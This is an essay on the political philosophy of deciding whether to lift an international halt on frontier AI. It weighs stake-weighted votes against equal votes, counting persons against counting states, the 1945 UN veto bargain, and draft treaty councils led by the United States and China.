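Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* (2007), suggests another measure, the largest difference in value for a person between the possible outcomes of the decision. If a catastrophe counts as one of those outcomes and the benefits arrive whether or not it happens, Ruth's outcomes range from 12 down to −88, and Omar's and Lin's from 2 down to −98. The gap is 100 for all three, so they have equal votes and the halt stays.

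Tännsjö's measure fits the idea that people deserve a say over anything that could transform or end their lives. However, it doesn't account for probability, so someone with a one-in-a-billion chance of death would get as many votes as someone with a 5% chance. The theorem's guarantee also no longer holds under this measure, because here the vote keeps the halt even though lifting it has the higher expected total. Neither measure is obviously right, and the result depends on which one is used.

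On the measure that subtracts losses from benefits, the outcome is very sensitive to the probability of disaster. The three people's combined benefit is 16, and their combined expected loss is 300 times the probability. Weighted votes therefore lift the halt if the probability is below about 5.3% and keep it above that. Informed people's estimates of the danger from advanced AI differ by far more than a third of a percentage point.

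At a 50% chance of disaster, the stakes would be −38, −48 and −48. Everyone would vote to keep the halt, and their votes would have nearly equal weight, because the danger would be much larger than the differences in what they hoped to gain. The argument that equal stakes justify equal votes is therefore strongest when voters have least to disagree about. Differences in hoped-for gains become decisive only once the danger has fallen far enough for some people, but not others, to expect a net gain, which is also when governments are likely to seriously propose lifting the halt.

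### Comparison and exaggeration

Critics object that nobody can compare one person's interests with another's. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that their theorem relies on such comparisons, but they offer the principle as a general guide rather than a ready-made method. Hospitals routinely make rough comparisons when they treat a heart attack before a sprained ankle. But a weighted vote on a halt would depend on much harder comparisons, such as one country's hope of better medicine against another's hope of faster growth.

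If officials could measure everyone's stakes, voting might also seem unnecessary. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that officials need to know only how large each stake is, while the vote reveals which option people prefer. This answer works for a new airport, where people who live beside the runway plainly have a lot at stake, but some may want quiet and others may want jobs. It works less well for a halt, because Ruth's weight of 7 comes from subtracting 5 from 12, and whoever does that subtraction already knows which option serves her interest.

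People would also have an incentive to exaggerate their stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, a voter can do no better than to vote sincerely. Before then, however, a government that wanted to end the halt could claim that its people would gain enormously, and one that wanted to keep it could claim that its people were unusually vulnerable. Officials could instead rely on public facts such as age, income and rates of disease, though Angell and Huseby acknowledge that collecting these person by person might invade people's privacy. But officials could not tell from these facts what AI will do to the voters. They would need a forecast, and whoever supplied it would largely decide the vote, whereas equal votes would let people each act on their own forecast. Lagerspetz's complaint that weighted voting presupposes agreement on the disputed questions therefore has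 particular force here.

In 2014, Ana Tanasoca and Goodin, whose argument would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything, proposed a different way to recognise unequal interests. As Angell and Huseby describe it, everyone has the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. People who cared most about the halt could use more of their votes on it, and anyone who overstated their concern would have fewer votes left for other decisions.

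Angell and Huseby argue that Goodin and Tanasoca's view has a strange implication. A vote in a powerful country already gives a person more power over the world, so a French citizen with an interest in Australian decisions should have less weight there than a Swedish citizen with the same interest. They admit that this is somewhat speculative, because Goodin and Tanasoca do not explain how to measure a state's power. If this reasoning is right, Americans and Chinese should have less weight than Portuguese in a world vote on a halt, which is the reverse of weighting votes by capability. Angell and Huseby object that the French citizen would lose some control over his life just to equalise votes. An American could make the same objection to having less weight in a vote on a halt, since his survival could depend on the result.

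Voting weights can also be misleading in a small council. Suppose three members have two votes each and a fourth has one. Any two of the larger members have four of the seven votes, so the fourth member can never change a majority decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that two voters can share power in only three ways: one decides alone, the other decides alone, or both must agree. A council of the United States and China would be limited to these three arrangements, so it could reflect its members' stakes only roughly, and everyone else's even less.

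### Equal votes and equal status

Some philosophers derive equal votes from people's equal standing instead. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that because people disagree about justice, to live under common laws they need to settle their disagreements in a way that lets everyone see that society treats them as equals. He calls this public equality, and it includes giving each person an equal say.

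Christiano still takes stakes into account. He holds that an equal say is inherently just where people have roughly equal stakes. They do in what he calls a common world, where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. He thinks modern states are often common worlds because so much in their citizens' lives depends on the same laws, courts and schools.

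People's stakes in collective decisions are much less equal across the whole world, according to *Global Democracy* (Oxford University Press, 2019), a textbook case study. Trade with other countries makes up only 10 to 15% of some economies and 60 to 70% of others. If everyone had an equal vote in a world assembly, people with little at stake could outvote people whose lives depended on its decisions, which would fail to treat them as equals. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that Christiano must regard law made this way as illegitimate. For treaties, Christiano (2016) calls for equal bargaining power among states, or at least power in proportion to their populations and major stakes, in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*.

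These objections are aimed at institutions that would make rules on trade, pollution and other matters that affect countries very unevenly. Lifting a halt might end human life, so the decision affects all of everyone's fundamental interests. In terms of danger, humanity is closer to a common world in this decision than in almost any other. The benefits may still be unequal, as they are for Ruth. Christiano's standard therefore supports equal votes on lifting a halt if the danger dominates the decision, but it is less clear what the standard supports otherwise.

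The philosopher Niko Kolodny defends equal votes without appealing to stakes. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) bases the case for democracy on social equality, the idea that people should relate to one another with nobody ranked above anybody else. He denies that the case rests on democracy giving people what they want or realising a kind of self-government. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes his conclusion that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say". On this view, Ruth's larger gain does not justify giving her seven votes and Omar three, because she would then have greater authority than he has over a decision that may kill him.

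*Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* replies that people with unequal votes can still relate as equals if their stakes also differ, and that unequal votes are sometimes more just. This is convincing where the weights change from one decision to the next. A villager who has less say than her neighbour about the neighbour's lane, but more say about her own, is still her neighbour's equal. The argument is less convincing for the decision to end a halt, because the world may make that decision only once and the extra votes could go to people who already have more power.

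Kolodny's argument concerns people who live in a society together, which makes it harder to apply to an international halt. An American and a Nigerian who never deal with each other may seem to have no relationship that could be unequal. But if officials in Washington and Beijing can expose Nigerians to a risk of death, and Nigerians can do nothing comparable in return, they have an extremely unequal relationship. This seems enough for the argument to apply to a halt, even if it does not show that people everywhere should have equal votes on everything.

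People may want more from a vote than equality. Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, contrast the view that everyone should have an equal say with the view that everyone should have enough of a say. If billions of people had one vote each, they would have an equal say but almost no individual influence. People in a small country might care less about having as many votes as Americans have than about having enough, together with other countries, to stop a reckless decision. How many votes that took would depend partly on how large a majority the rules required.

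Even so, equal votes are the better starting point for deciding whether to lift a halt. Unequal stakes are a good reason for unequal votes when people can measure the stakes and broadly agree on them, but here any measurement would depend on the forecasts in dispute. A group that wants extra votes should have to show that its stake is larger, using evidence the other voters can accept.

### People who do not exist yet

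Tännsjö argues that distant generations pose no problem for the affected-interests principle, because political decisions do not affect them. If they were affected, voting in proportion to stakes might require giving them enormous power, since extinction would prevent all future lives. Any major policy alters whom people meet and when they conceive their children, so within a few generations the people alive are different from those who would have lived under another policy. Someone born three centuries after a halt ended could not complain that ending it had made her worse off, because she would not otherwise have existed. Tännsjö thinks that people who never come to exist are not affected either, so on his view a decision that ended humanity would affect nobody in the distant future.

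This rescues the principle by no longer applying it to what many people regard as the worst part of extinction. It also leaves out people whom a decision clearly affects, including living children who are too young to vote.

Tännsjö thinks voters should still consider the distant future, because an action such as careless disposal of nuclear waste can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular. A vote about the future should therefore aim to find the morally correct answer rather than add up the voters' interests. The usual support for this kind of voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If voters are on average more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer. Voters may not meet that condition on a subject as unfamiliar as the risk from advanced AI, and adding voters who do worse than chance makes a group less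 reliable. This approach also weakens the case for equal votes, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow that better-informed people may deserve more votes when everyone has the same interests and differs only in knowledge.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prefer to have trustees represent future generations, and they would give this role to the whole electorate instead of to parents or special representatives. If Ruth, Omar and Lin each held 1,000 extra votes on behalf of future people, they would have 1,007, 1,003 and 1,003 votes. The differences between their own stakes would hardly matter, and if they voted as before, the halt would stay by 2,006 to 1,007. But as trustees they would have to ask what was best for future people, and any of them might then vote differently.

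## Counting persons or counting states

Governments vote on treaties on behalf of their people. Giving each government one vote on lifting a halt, as in the UN General Assembly, might seem the simplest way to give everyone at risk a say, but people's shares of the vote would be very unequal because countries differ so much in size. India has about 1.46 billion inhabitants and Tuvalu about 10,000, so a Tuvaluan's share of their country's vote would be more than 100,000 times an Indian's.

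The General Assembly has 193 members, so 97 make a majority. The 97 least populous range from Tuvalu to countries of about nine million, such as Austria and Israel, and together they have roughly 280 million people, or about 3.4% of humanity. Even a two-thirds majority of 129 states could represent less than 9%. The seven most populous countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) contain slightly more than half of humanity, but the other members could outvote them by 186 to 7. These are extreme cases, since the smallest states have no particular reason to vote together.

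### An example with fourteen states

Suppose fourteen states have agreed to a halt, and a simple majority can lift it. Each state votes as a block.

| State | Population | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300m | 70% |
| B | 1,400m | 25% |
| C | 1,450m | 4% |
| D | 200m | 1% |
| Ten small states together | 100m | 0% |

The treaty could give each state one vote, or it could weight votes by population or by computing power, a crude measure of capability.

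| In favour of lifting | Counting persons | Counting states | Counting computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C only | Yes, 1,750m to 1,700m | No, 2 to 12 | Yes, 74% |
| A and B only | No, 1,700m to 1,750m | No, 2 to 12 | Yes, 95% |

If the treaty counts states, a majority of persons is outvoted when A and C favour lifting the halt. The same happens if the treaty counts computing power and A and B favour lifting it. A has 70% of the computing power, so it would win every vote counted that way, and B's 25% would make no difference unless the rules required a larger majority.

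Counting states has the opposite fault. If the small states have ten million people each, any eight of them form a majority of the fourteen states but have 2.3% of the population.

Small states could still affect the outcome if votes were weighted by population. If three of them joined A and B, a vote to end the halt would pass by 1,730 million to 1,720 million. But each would have only 0.3% of the votes. A small state that wants a fourteenth of the votes needs an argument about states, because the equal value of its people justifies only a share proportional to its population.

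### What sovereign equality means

That argument is sovereign equality, the principle of international law that states have equal legal standing whatever their size or power. Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015) trace it to Hugo Grotius and other early modern jurists. Its most famous statement is by the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who reasoned in 1758 that nations consist of men, that men are naturally free and equal, and that nations must therefore be so too (Koskenniemi and Kari, *Sovereign Equality*, 2020). He added that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant is, and that "a small republic is no less a sovereign state than the most powerful kingdom".

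Comparing a small republic and a large kingdom to a dwarf and a giant is a good argument for the republic's independence, since a kingdom has no more right to order a republic about than a giant has to order a dwarf about. But it is a poor argument for equal votes, because the dwarf and the giant are one person each, whereas a republic may have ten thousand people and a kingdom a billion. If nations are equal because their members are, it is odd to give each nation one vote, which makes a person in the republic count for more than a person in the kingdom.

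Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of all its members. The Charter's preamble, which Marshall (2020) quotes in *All Together Now*, affirms "the equal rights of men and women and of nations large and small". People and nations can both have equal rights, such as freedom from torture or invasion, but giving each person an equal vote conflicts with giving each state one, as the example of the fourteen states shows.

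International law has mostly resolved the conflict in favour of states. Within a country the rule of law protects citizens from arbitrary power, but as The Broker's *Human inequality puts sovereign equality to the test* observes, states make international law to regulate relations among themselves, and its formal protections go to them. Kingsbury (1999), in *Sovereignty and Inequality*, says that the formal equality of states masks actual inequality and has long spared international lawyers from thinking about it.

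*The Great Powers, sovereign equality and the making of the United Nations* (Simpson, 2004) describes sovereign equality as an entitlement to some sort of equality under the law, before the law, or in its creation. The book containing this chapter distinguishes three kinds. Formal equality means that courts apply the law to all states alike. Legislative equality means that states take part in making law on equal terms, and that no new law binds a state without its consent. Existential equality is a state's right to exist, keep its territory and choose its own form of government.

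A halt could satisfy formal equality by applying the same limit and inspections to American, Chinese and Portuguese data centres. Bombing a data centre in a country that has not signed the agreement would raise a question of existential equality. Weighted votes conflict with legislative equality, so a state can object to them even if inspectors treat it like every other state.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen pointed out in a 1944 article that formal equality guarantees little. It requires states to have the same rights and duties under the same conditions, but a rule that grants privileges to any state that is a great power meets this requirement. A halt could similarly give a veto to any state whose companies can train a frontier system. Portugal would be entitled to a veto if it met this condition, but the halt would forbid it from ever doing so.

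Kelsen, whom Koskenniemi and Kari quote, proposed making a court with compulsory jurisdiction the main organ of the new international organisation, so that an impartial body would establish the facts on which the law depended. The founders of the UN declined. Time's *This Is It*, a report on the finished Charter, noted that only nations that accepted the court's jurisdiction would have to appear before it. In a halt, a court like the one Kelsen proposed could help decide whether a company had exceeded the limit. It would be less useful for setting the limit, which is not purely a question of fact.

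### The objection to weighted votes

A state that opposes weighted votes can argue that sovereignty means not being subordinate to anyone, and that it would be subordinate to other states if they could change the rules of a halt over its objection because they have more chips.

This objection applies just as much to weighting by population. In the example, B and C have 83% of the people, so together they could impose any terms on the other twelve states. A supporter of equal votes for persons therefore cannot consistently appeal to sovereign equality against capability-based weighting. Even one vote per state lets a majority overrule a minority, so the objection, taken strictly, leads to unanimity, which is how the League of Nations worked.

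A better reason to take the objection seriously is that powerful states have a bad record of deciding which other peoples count as equals. In 1879 the Institut de droit international, a society of leading jurists, reported on whether the European law of nations could apply to "Oriental" ones. Koskenniemi and Kari recount that all its European experts thought the time had not yet come for Europeans to give up their legal privileges in those countries. Forty years later the League's Covenant placed former colonies under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", on the grounds that their peoples could not yet stand by themselves. Japan asked for a clause on racial equality. David Hunter Miller, an American who helped draft the Covenant, remarked privately that any version with a real effect "would, of course, be impossible". Many delegations supported the proposal, but it failed because the vote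 was not unanimous.

In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. Many of its members were by then former colonies. Governments with this history have reason to distrust any new scale on which they score zero, including computing power. Their distrust puts the burden of proof on those who want to use that scale, though computing power may still be relevant to who should decide, since it measures something real in a way that "civilisation" did not.

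The usual reply is that sovereign states can consent to unequal rights, just as a person can agree to own a tenth of a company, and that they have often done so. The 1944 agreements that created the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund made each member's voting power depend on its contributions and shares, and the International Atomic Energy Agency favours technically advanced members when filling seats on its board. On this view, weighted votes in a halt would not violate any state's sovereignty if every state bound by them had agreed to them.

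The reply is legally correct. Whether it also shows that unequal rights are legitimate depends on what alternatives the weaker states had, and the founding of the UN is a good test case.

### The veto bargain of 1945

James (2023) explains in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* that League decisions needed the agreement of every member present, except on procedure and a few other matters. At the League's peak, this meant up to 58 vetoes in its Assembly. Japan used its veto to block a resolution condemning its invasion of Manchuria in 1931. Wartime leaders concluded that the next organisation needed fewer vetoes, and the states that designed it proposed to keep them for themselves.

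Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the Security Council's voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. Any decision would need seven votes from the Council's eleven members. Except on procedure, those seven had to include all five permanent members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France. A party to a dispute would sometimes have to abstain. The other governments did not receive their invitations to the founding conference in San Francisco until March.

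According to *The Participation of the Australian Government in International Debate on the Composition* (Scott, 2007), 17 of the 44 states at the opening offered amendments to the formula, ranging from minor clarifications to abolishing the veto. Many also wanted more elected seats on the Council. The Netherlands complained that the plan asked smaller powers to "perpetuate and legalise an existing de-facto position of inferiority". Turkey thought that sovereign equality required the General Assembly to have the final say on peace and security.

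Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, was the most persistent critic of the veto, but his demand was fairly modest. He accepted that the great powers needed a veto over sanctions and the use of force, and wanted to remove it from the peaceful settlement of disputes, where the Council would only recommend negotiation or arbitration.

The smaller states had trouble even finding out what the veto covered. Forde and Evatt (1945) reported in a cable home, *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, that New Zealand had invited the sponsoring powers to explain and only Britain had accepted. Britain's representative gave a personal opinion that the veto would not block inquiry into a dispute. A subcommittee then sent the sponsors 23 written questions. The sponsors replied on 7 June with a joint statement that no permanent member could prevent the Council from discussing a situation. They would not give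 up the veto over peaceful settlement, because even mild steps might "initiate a chain of events" that ended in enforcement.

By the time Evatt's amendment came to a vote on 12 June, the great powers had made it clear that there would be no UN without the veto. The amendment failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, so the great powers won with the votes of fewer than half of the delegations.

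The smaller states got some things in return. The sponsors' promise about discussion still held. *The San Francisco Conference* (2020), a chronology, records a settlement with Evatt on 20 June that confirmed the General Assembly's right to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and, with some exceptions, to make recommendations. The rules for electing temporary Council members would take account of geography and contributions to peace. Australia counted 26 of its 38 substantive amendments, though not the one on the veto, as adopted in substance or made unnecessary by other changes.

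They did worst on the rules for amending the Charter. Australia proposed that amendments should need the agreement of only three of the five permanent members, but the powers insisted on all five. The others got a promise that the Assembly would consider holding a review conference in 1955, but any changes the conference proposed would still need the approval of every permanent member. The Council added four elected seats in 1965, but by 2005 repeated attempts at deeper reform had failed. States that accepted the veto in 1945 to get the United Nations started were therefore accepting it more or less permanently.

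### What their consent was worth

The great powers had arguments for this bargain besides their strength. Senator Tom Connally, speaking for the United States, later defended unanimity by saying that a Council decision taken against a permanent member's determined opposition would mean war. The Soviet jurist Eugene Korovin wrote in 1946 that the privileges matched the great powers' obligations and served all states. The smaller states also wanted the organisation. Koskenniemi and Kari describe the hierarchy as something those states reluctantly accepted in exchange for a security system with broad membership. Several Latin American delegates later resented the accusation that they had abstained on the voting article under pressure.

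The argument's weak point is its claim that there was no alternative. The former judge Richard Goldstone, whom James quotes, has no doubt that the great powers would have stayed out of the United Nations without the veto. James argues that the number, holders and scope of the vetoes could all have been different. Both may be right, because a power that insisted on having a veto might still have accepted a different one. It is hard to believe that Washington or Moscow would have abandoned the project over Evatt's amendment, which left them their veto over force. But the American Senate had kept the United States out of the League, and no small state could safely assume that the great powers were bluffing. Simpson concludes that San Francisco legitimised the great powers' dominance despite the weaker states' reluctance.

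The smaller states' signatures gave the UN sociological legitimacy, which it badly needed. The signatures are weaker evidence that the great powers had a right to the veto, because those states would probably have signed a somewhat better or worse deal too.

The United States and China could similarly offer the rest of the world a halt on their terms or none at all. They would have more bargaining power than the great powers had in 1945, but a weaker moral position. In 1945 small states mainly wanted protection from some future aggressor, and the great powers were not proposing to start a war if the conference refused the veto. Without an AI halt, the danger would come from the two states' own companies, so offering to stop endangering people only if they accept an inferior status looks much like a threat.

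A government that honestly thinks its companies' systems are safe will disagree, and will see any restraint as a concession for which it may ask for something in return. Small states might also be wise to accept the offer, because an unfair halt may be much better for them than none. But their acceptance would be a reason to keep the agreement, and only a weak reason to think its terms are fair.

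Consent also weakens over time. Koskenniemi and Kari note that by the 1960s most UN members had not helped draft the Charter. They had joined an organisation whose rules they could not change. If a halt has to begin with unequal votes, Australia's failed proposal on amendments is a more useful model than the Charter's rule, because it would let states renegotiate the terms without the consent of every state they favour.

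### Whether governments can cast their people's votes

Giving governments votes in proportion to population still does not count persons directly, because each government casts all of its country's votes together. Suppose pollsters could find out what people in the fourteen states think about lifting the halt.

| State | Population | Share in favour | People in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300m | 60% | 180m |
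| B | 1,400m | 40% | 560m |
| C | 1,450m | 55% | 797.5m |
| D | 200m | 30% | 60m |
| Ten small states together | 100m | 30% | 30m |
| Total | 3,450m | 47% | 1,627.5m |

If every government follows its own majority, A and C vote to lift the halt and win by 1,750 million to 1,700 million, even though 53% of the people want to keep it. The minorities in A and C are counted as votes to lift the halt, and C's government casts 42% of the world's votes with only a narrow majority at home.

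Real governments would follow their publics less closely than this. Voters choose a government for its record on taxes, schools and other issues, and few have had an election in which AI was the main issue. Many governments also know little about the subject. Natorski notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI governance. The others might follow an ally's advice, and their votes would then add to the ally's power.

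Unelected governments pose a more basic difficulty. If C is a dictatorship, its ruler casts the votes of 1,450 million people who have never authorised him to do so. Weighting by population makes this worse, because with one vote per state he would have a fourteenth of the total. China, with about a sixth of humanity, holds no competitive national elections, so the problem would arise in any real halt.

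Leaders have claimed to speak for populations with little authority before. In his 1943 Christmas broadcast, which James quotes, Roosevelt said that Britain, the Soviet Union, China, the United States and their allies represented more than three-quarters of the world's population. The four countries alone had well under half. To reach three-quarters, Roosevelt had to count the allies and, almost certainly, the colonies, including several hundred million Indians whom Britain had not consulted.

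International law avoids the problem by disregarding how a government came to power. Green (2023), in *A political theory of state equality*, defends the view that states are legally equal even when they are neither democratically legitimate nor just. This makes sense for many purposes, since the citizens of a dictatorship need their country's borders and treaty rights as much as anyone. But neither a state's right to be left alone nor any right a dictator has to sign for it entitles him to say that its people have agreed to run a risk.

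Denying unelected governments a vote would leave their people, who already have no say at home, with none abroad either, although they face the same danger. Someone would have to judge which elections were good enough, and "advanced nations" have a poor record of judging the rest. A halt that excluded China would also leave out one of the two states that most need to be restrained.

It seems better to treat such a government as a trustee whose claims deserve more trust on some matters than on others. A dictator has as much reason as his people to fear a catastrophe, but his interests differ from theirs on how AI should be used. He might accept a considerable risk to get a system that could watch every citizen and replace disloyal officials, even though his people might be worse off with that system if no catastrophe occurred. Elected leaders can also take risks for bad reasons, such as an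 approaching election, but their voters can at least object in public.

A treaty could therefore require better evidence of popular support for lifting a halt than for keeping it. A government that wanted its whole population counted in favour of lifting might have to hold a free referendum, or let an independent body question a random sample of citizens in private. Otherwise it could still vote as a state, but its population would not be counted in favour. In the example, if C could not meet the requirement, only A's 300 million would count towards lifting. China would probably refuse to sign such a treaty, and the United States might not want to hold a referendum either.

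## The case for letting capable states decide

The case for capability-based weighting starts from the fact that a treaty does not bind China if China refuses to sign it. A halt fails unless the states able to build frontier AI comply, and those states will not accept a rule that lets others outvote them. Even a fair vote protects no one if its result is not carried out, so the states able to build frontier AI should decide.

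Someone who thinks that everyone at risk deserves an equal say could still accept this argument, because it is about what would work. A Nigerian is safer under a halt that the United States and China run for their own reasons than under a perfectly fair one that they ignore. Defenders can therefore argue that letting capable states decide also serves the people left out of the decision.

### A council of two

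Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on this reasoning, and write that power over the treaty "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". Article III creates an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections that one party demands of another, and appoints a Director-General to run a technical body. The Council can act only if both members agree, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the limit on training immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

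Other parties have much less influence. The Council may invite parties of its choice to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote. Any party can recommend an amendment, which the Council must consider but can reject. The Council can also amend the treaty without the other parties' consent. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power over the text. The Council's members, however, pay the whole regular budget.

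The two powers would also make decisions inside other countries. Suppose a Brazilian university joined the regime and wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the ban threshold but high enough to be monitored. An American and a Chinese inspector on site would both have to approve the run in writing. As a last resort, the draft lets a party attack a data centre if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence there. The Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. If a finding against a member counts as a Council decision, which is the natural reading, the United States and China could each block any finding against itself.

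Scher and colleagues defend the small council mainly on the grounds that a smaller group can change the rules faster. They expect that states with significant power or leverage over AI may join later, and leave the details to negotiation. The consensus rule also gives outsiders some protection. The draft treaty has no expiry date, so the limits stay in place as long as either power wants to keep them. But if both powers want to lift the halt, perhaps because each has decided that the profits justify the danger, nobody else could stop them.

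A rather different draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. Under Article III of the draft, a conference of all parties, with one vote each, sets overall policy and elects ten members of a fifteen-seat council. The other five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto. If the council cannot reach consensus on a change to the limits within 24 hours, it decides by majority. The ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones, and at a meeting with the minimum attendance of ten, six votes would be enough to change the limits.

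The two drafts share much of their wording, including the Director-General's emergency powers and the list of technical divisions. The same inspection system can evidently work under either council, so the choice of council depends on what the frontier states would accept and on what is fair.

### Building, enforcing and obstructing

A halt needs both the United States and China, because it would achieve very little if either ignored it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Finke assumes a gap of about seven months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". These figures cover only the time needed to reach the present frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence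 would take.

The longer estimate is a problem for a council of two. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so for most of that time it would depend on restraint by countries outside the Council. They answer that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work. This may be true, but it changes the argument. The halt needs every potential builder to comply, and weaker ones may comply because they have no choice. The United States and China get to decide partly because they can build AI, but also because nobody can force them to comply.

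Other states are also hard to force into a halt. The power to build frontier AI is different from the power to enforce a halt, which takes intelligence services, economic leverage and sometimes armed force. A state also has the power to obstruct a halt if its refusal to cooperate would seriously damage it. The Netherlands cannot train a frontier system by itself, but ASML's machines would help a country outside the agreement make advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Pakistan is not close to the frontier, but bombing a data centre there would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state.

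If the states whose cooperation a halt requires should decide, then different states should make different decisions. The states building AI have to agree to stop, the suppliers have to control where chips and chipmaking equipment go, and the states with intelligence services and the power to impose sanctions have to catch violators. A council of the United States and China would include the main builders, two of the strongest enforcers and one leading supplier, since American companies design most AI chips and make much of the equipment used to manufacture them. It would leave out Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose cooperation the halt would also need.

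Taiwan is the clearest example. It produces most of the world's AI chips, so tracking new chips depends heavily on its help. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan would then have obligations but not even the right to attend the review conference, because of a dispute over its status that is unrelated to its capability.

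Suppliers have demanded a share of power before. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) is a history of how states negotiated the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It records that at a meeting in 1956 Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, claimed seats for producers as a right because without them "there would be no Agency". Most of Belgium's uranium came from the Congo, which it ruled as a colony, so on this argument Belgium earned a seat from the Congolese people's ore while they earned nothing. Control of a resource may explain why others have to bargain with a state, but it does not show that the state deserves that control.

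### Whether they would refuse to be outvoted

Scher and colleagues say their Executive Council emulates the Board of Governors of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out nuclear inspections. The board also works very differently from a council of two.

The IAEA statute reserves seats on its board for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, as chosen by the outgoing board. If the ten leave any of eight regions unrepresented, the most advanced member from that region also gets a seat. Thirteen of the 35 seats go to technically advanced states in this way, and all the agency's members elect the other 22, mostly by regional quotas. Each board member has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority, and nobody has a veto.

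| | Scher and colleagues' council | If Anyone Builds It's council | IAEA board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Elected seats | 0 | 10 | 22 |
| Usual rule | Consensus | Majority | Majority |
| Can the elected members outvote the others? | There are none | Yes | Yes |

The IAEA's board was first planned as something closer to a council of the leading nuclear states. The American draft of 1955 reserved ten of its sixteen seats for the main contributors and producers. Mayhew recounts that other governments objected to these privileges. Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status", and India's delegate warned that domination by a few industrial countries would create a colonial situation in the atomic age. Egypt asked that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy prove it. The twelve governments drafting the statute eventually agreed on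 a board of 23. Reserved seats made up 63% of the board in the first draft and make up 37% today, and the United States and Russia are still members.

So powerful states sometimes accept a rule under which others can outvote them. But the board had no authority to take away American or Soviet nuclear weapons, so neither country could lose what it valued most in a vote there. In San Francisco in 1945, the great powers insisted on a veto in the Security Council, which might otherwise have acted against them. A council that could stop American companies from training new models would be more like the Security Council than the board. The frontier states will probably want a veto over the main limits on training, but the board's history suggests they could accept majority votes on inspections, staff and much else.

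How firmly they would insist depends on how dangerous they think the alternative is. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on controlling AI through special hardware, offer a simple model of when a state would keep to an agreement, and they extend it to the decision to join. The agreement is worth 1 to the state. Winning the race to advanced AI is worth W. Losing it is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe. If p is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe and q is the state's chance of winning otherwise, racing is worth

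W × (1 − p) × q.

The state prefers the agreement if this comes to less than 1. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, as in Aarne and Petrie's main example, and a leading state has an 80% chance of winning. Suppose also that giving up its veto would make the halt worth a tenth less to it (a figure invented for illustration), because other members might use their votes against the state.

| Chance of catastrophe from racing | Value of racing | Halt with a veto (1) | Halt without a veto (0.9) |
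|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 20% | 0.96 | Joins | Refuses |
| 50% | 0.60 | Joins | Joins |

The veto affects the state's choice only if the state puts the chance of catastrophe between about 17% and 25%. Below that range, the state would rather race than halt on any of these terms, and above it, the state would accept a halt even without a veto. If losing the veto reduced the halt's value to the state by three tenths, the range would extend to about 42%. Another assumption in the model is that defeat by a rival is as bad as extinction. A government that thought defeat less bad than extinction would find racing more attractive and might hold out for better terms.

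Frontier states might accept a halt under which they could be outvoted. Governments would hardly consider a halt unless they took the danger seriously, and the more seriously they take it, the less sense it makes to abandon the halt over voting rules. Other countries may fear a catastrophe just as much and have no chance of winning the race, so they are in a worse position to hold out for better terms. The frontier states can therefore expect favourable terms, but they wouldn't necessarily reject a halt they didn't fully control.

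A state needs a veto less if it can easily leave the halt. Finke expects signatories to want a plausible way out, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and warns that a state without one is more likely to break the rules. Scher and colleagues would make leaving very hard. A departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. Those terms would keep the halt intact, but they would also make a frontier state much more reluctant to join without a veto.

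### When their consent is not enough

The argument for capable states shows that a halt needs their agreement. An operation also needs the surgeon's agreement, but the patient's consent is still necessary. Even if the frontier states would refuse any halt without a veto, it would take a further reason to show that nobody else's agreement should be required.

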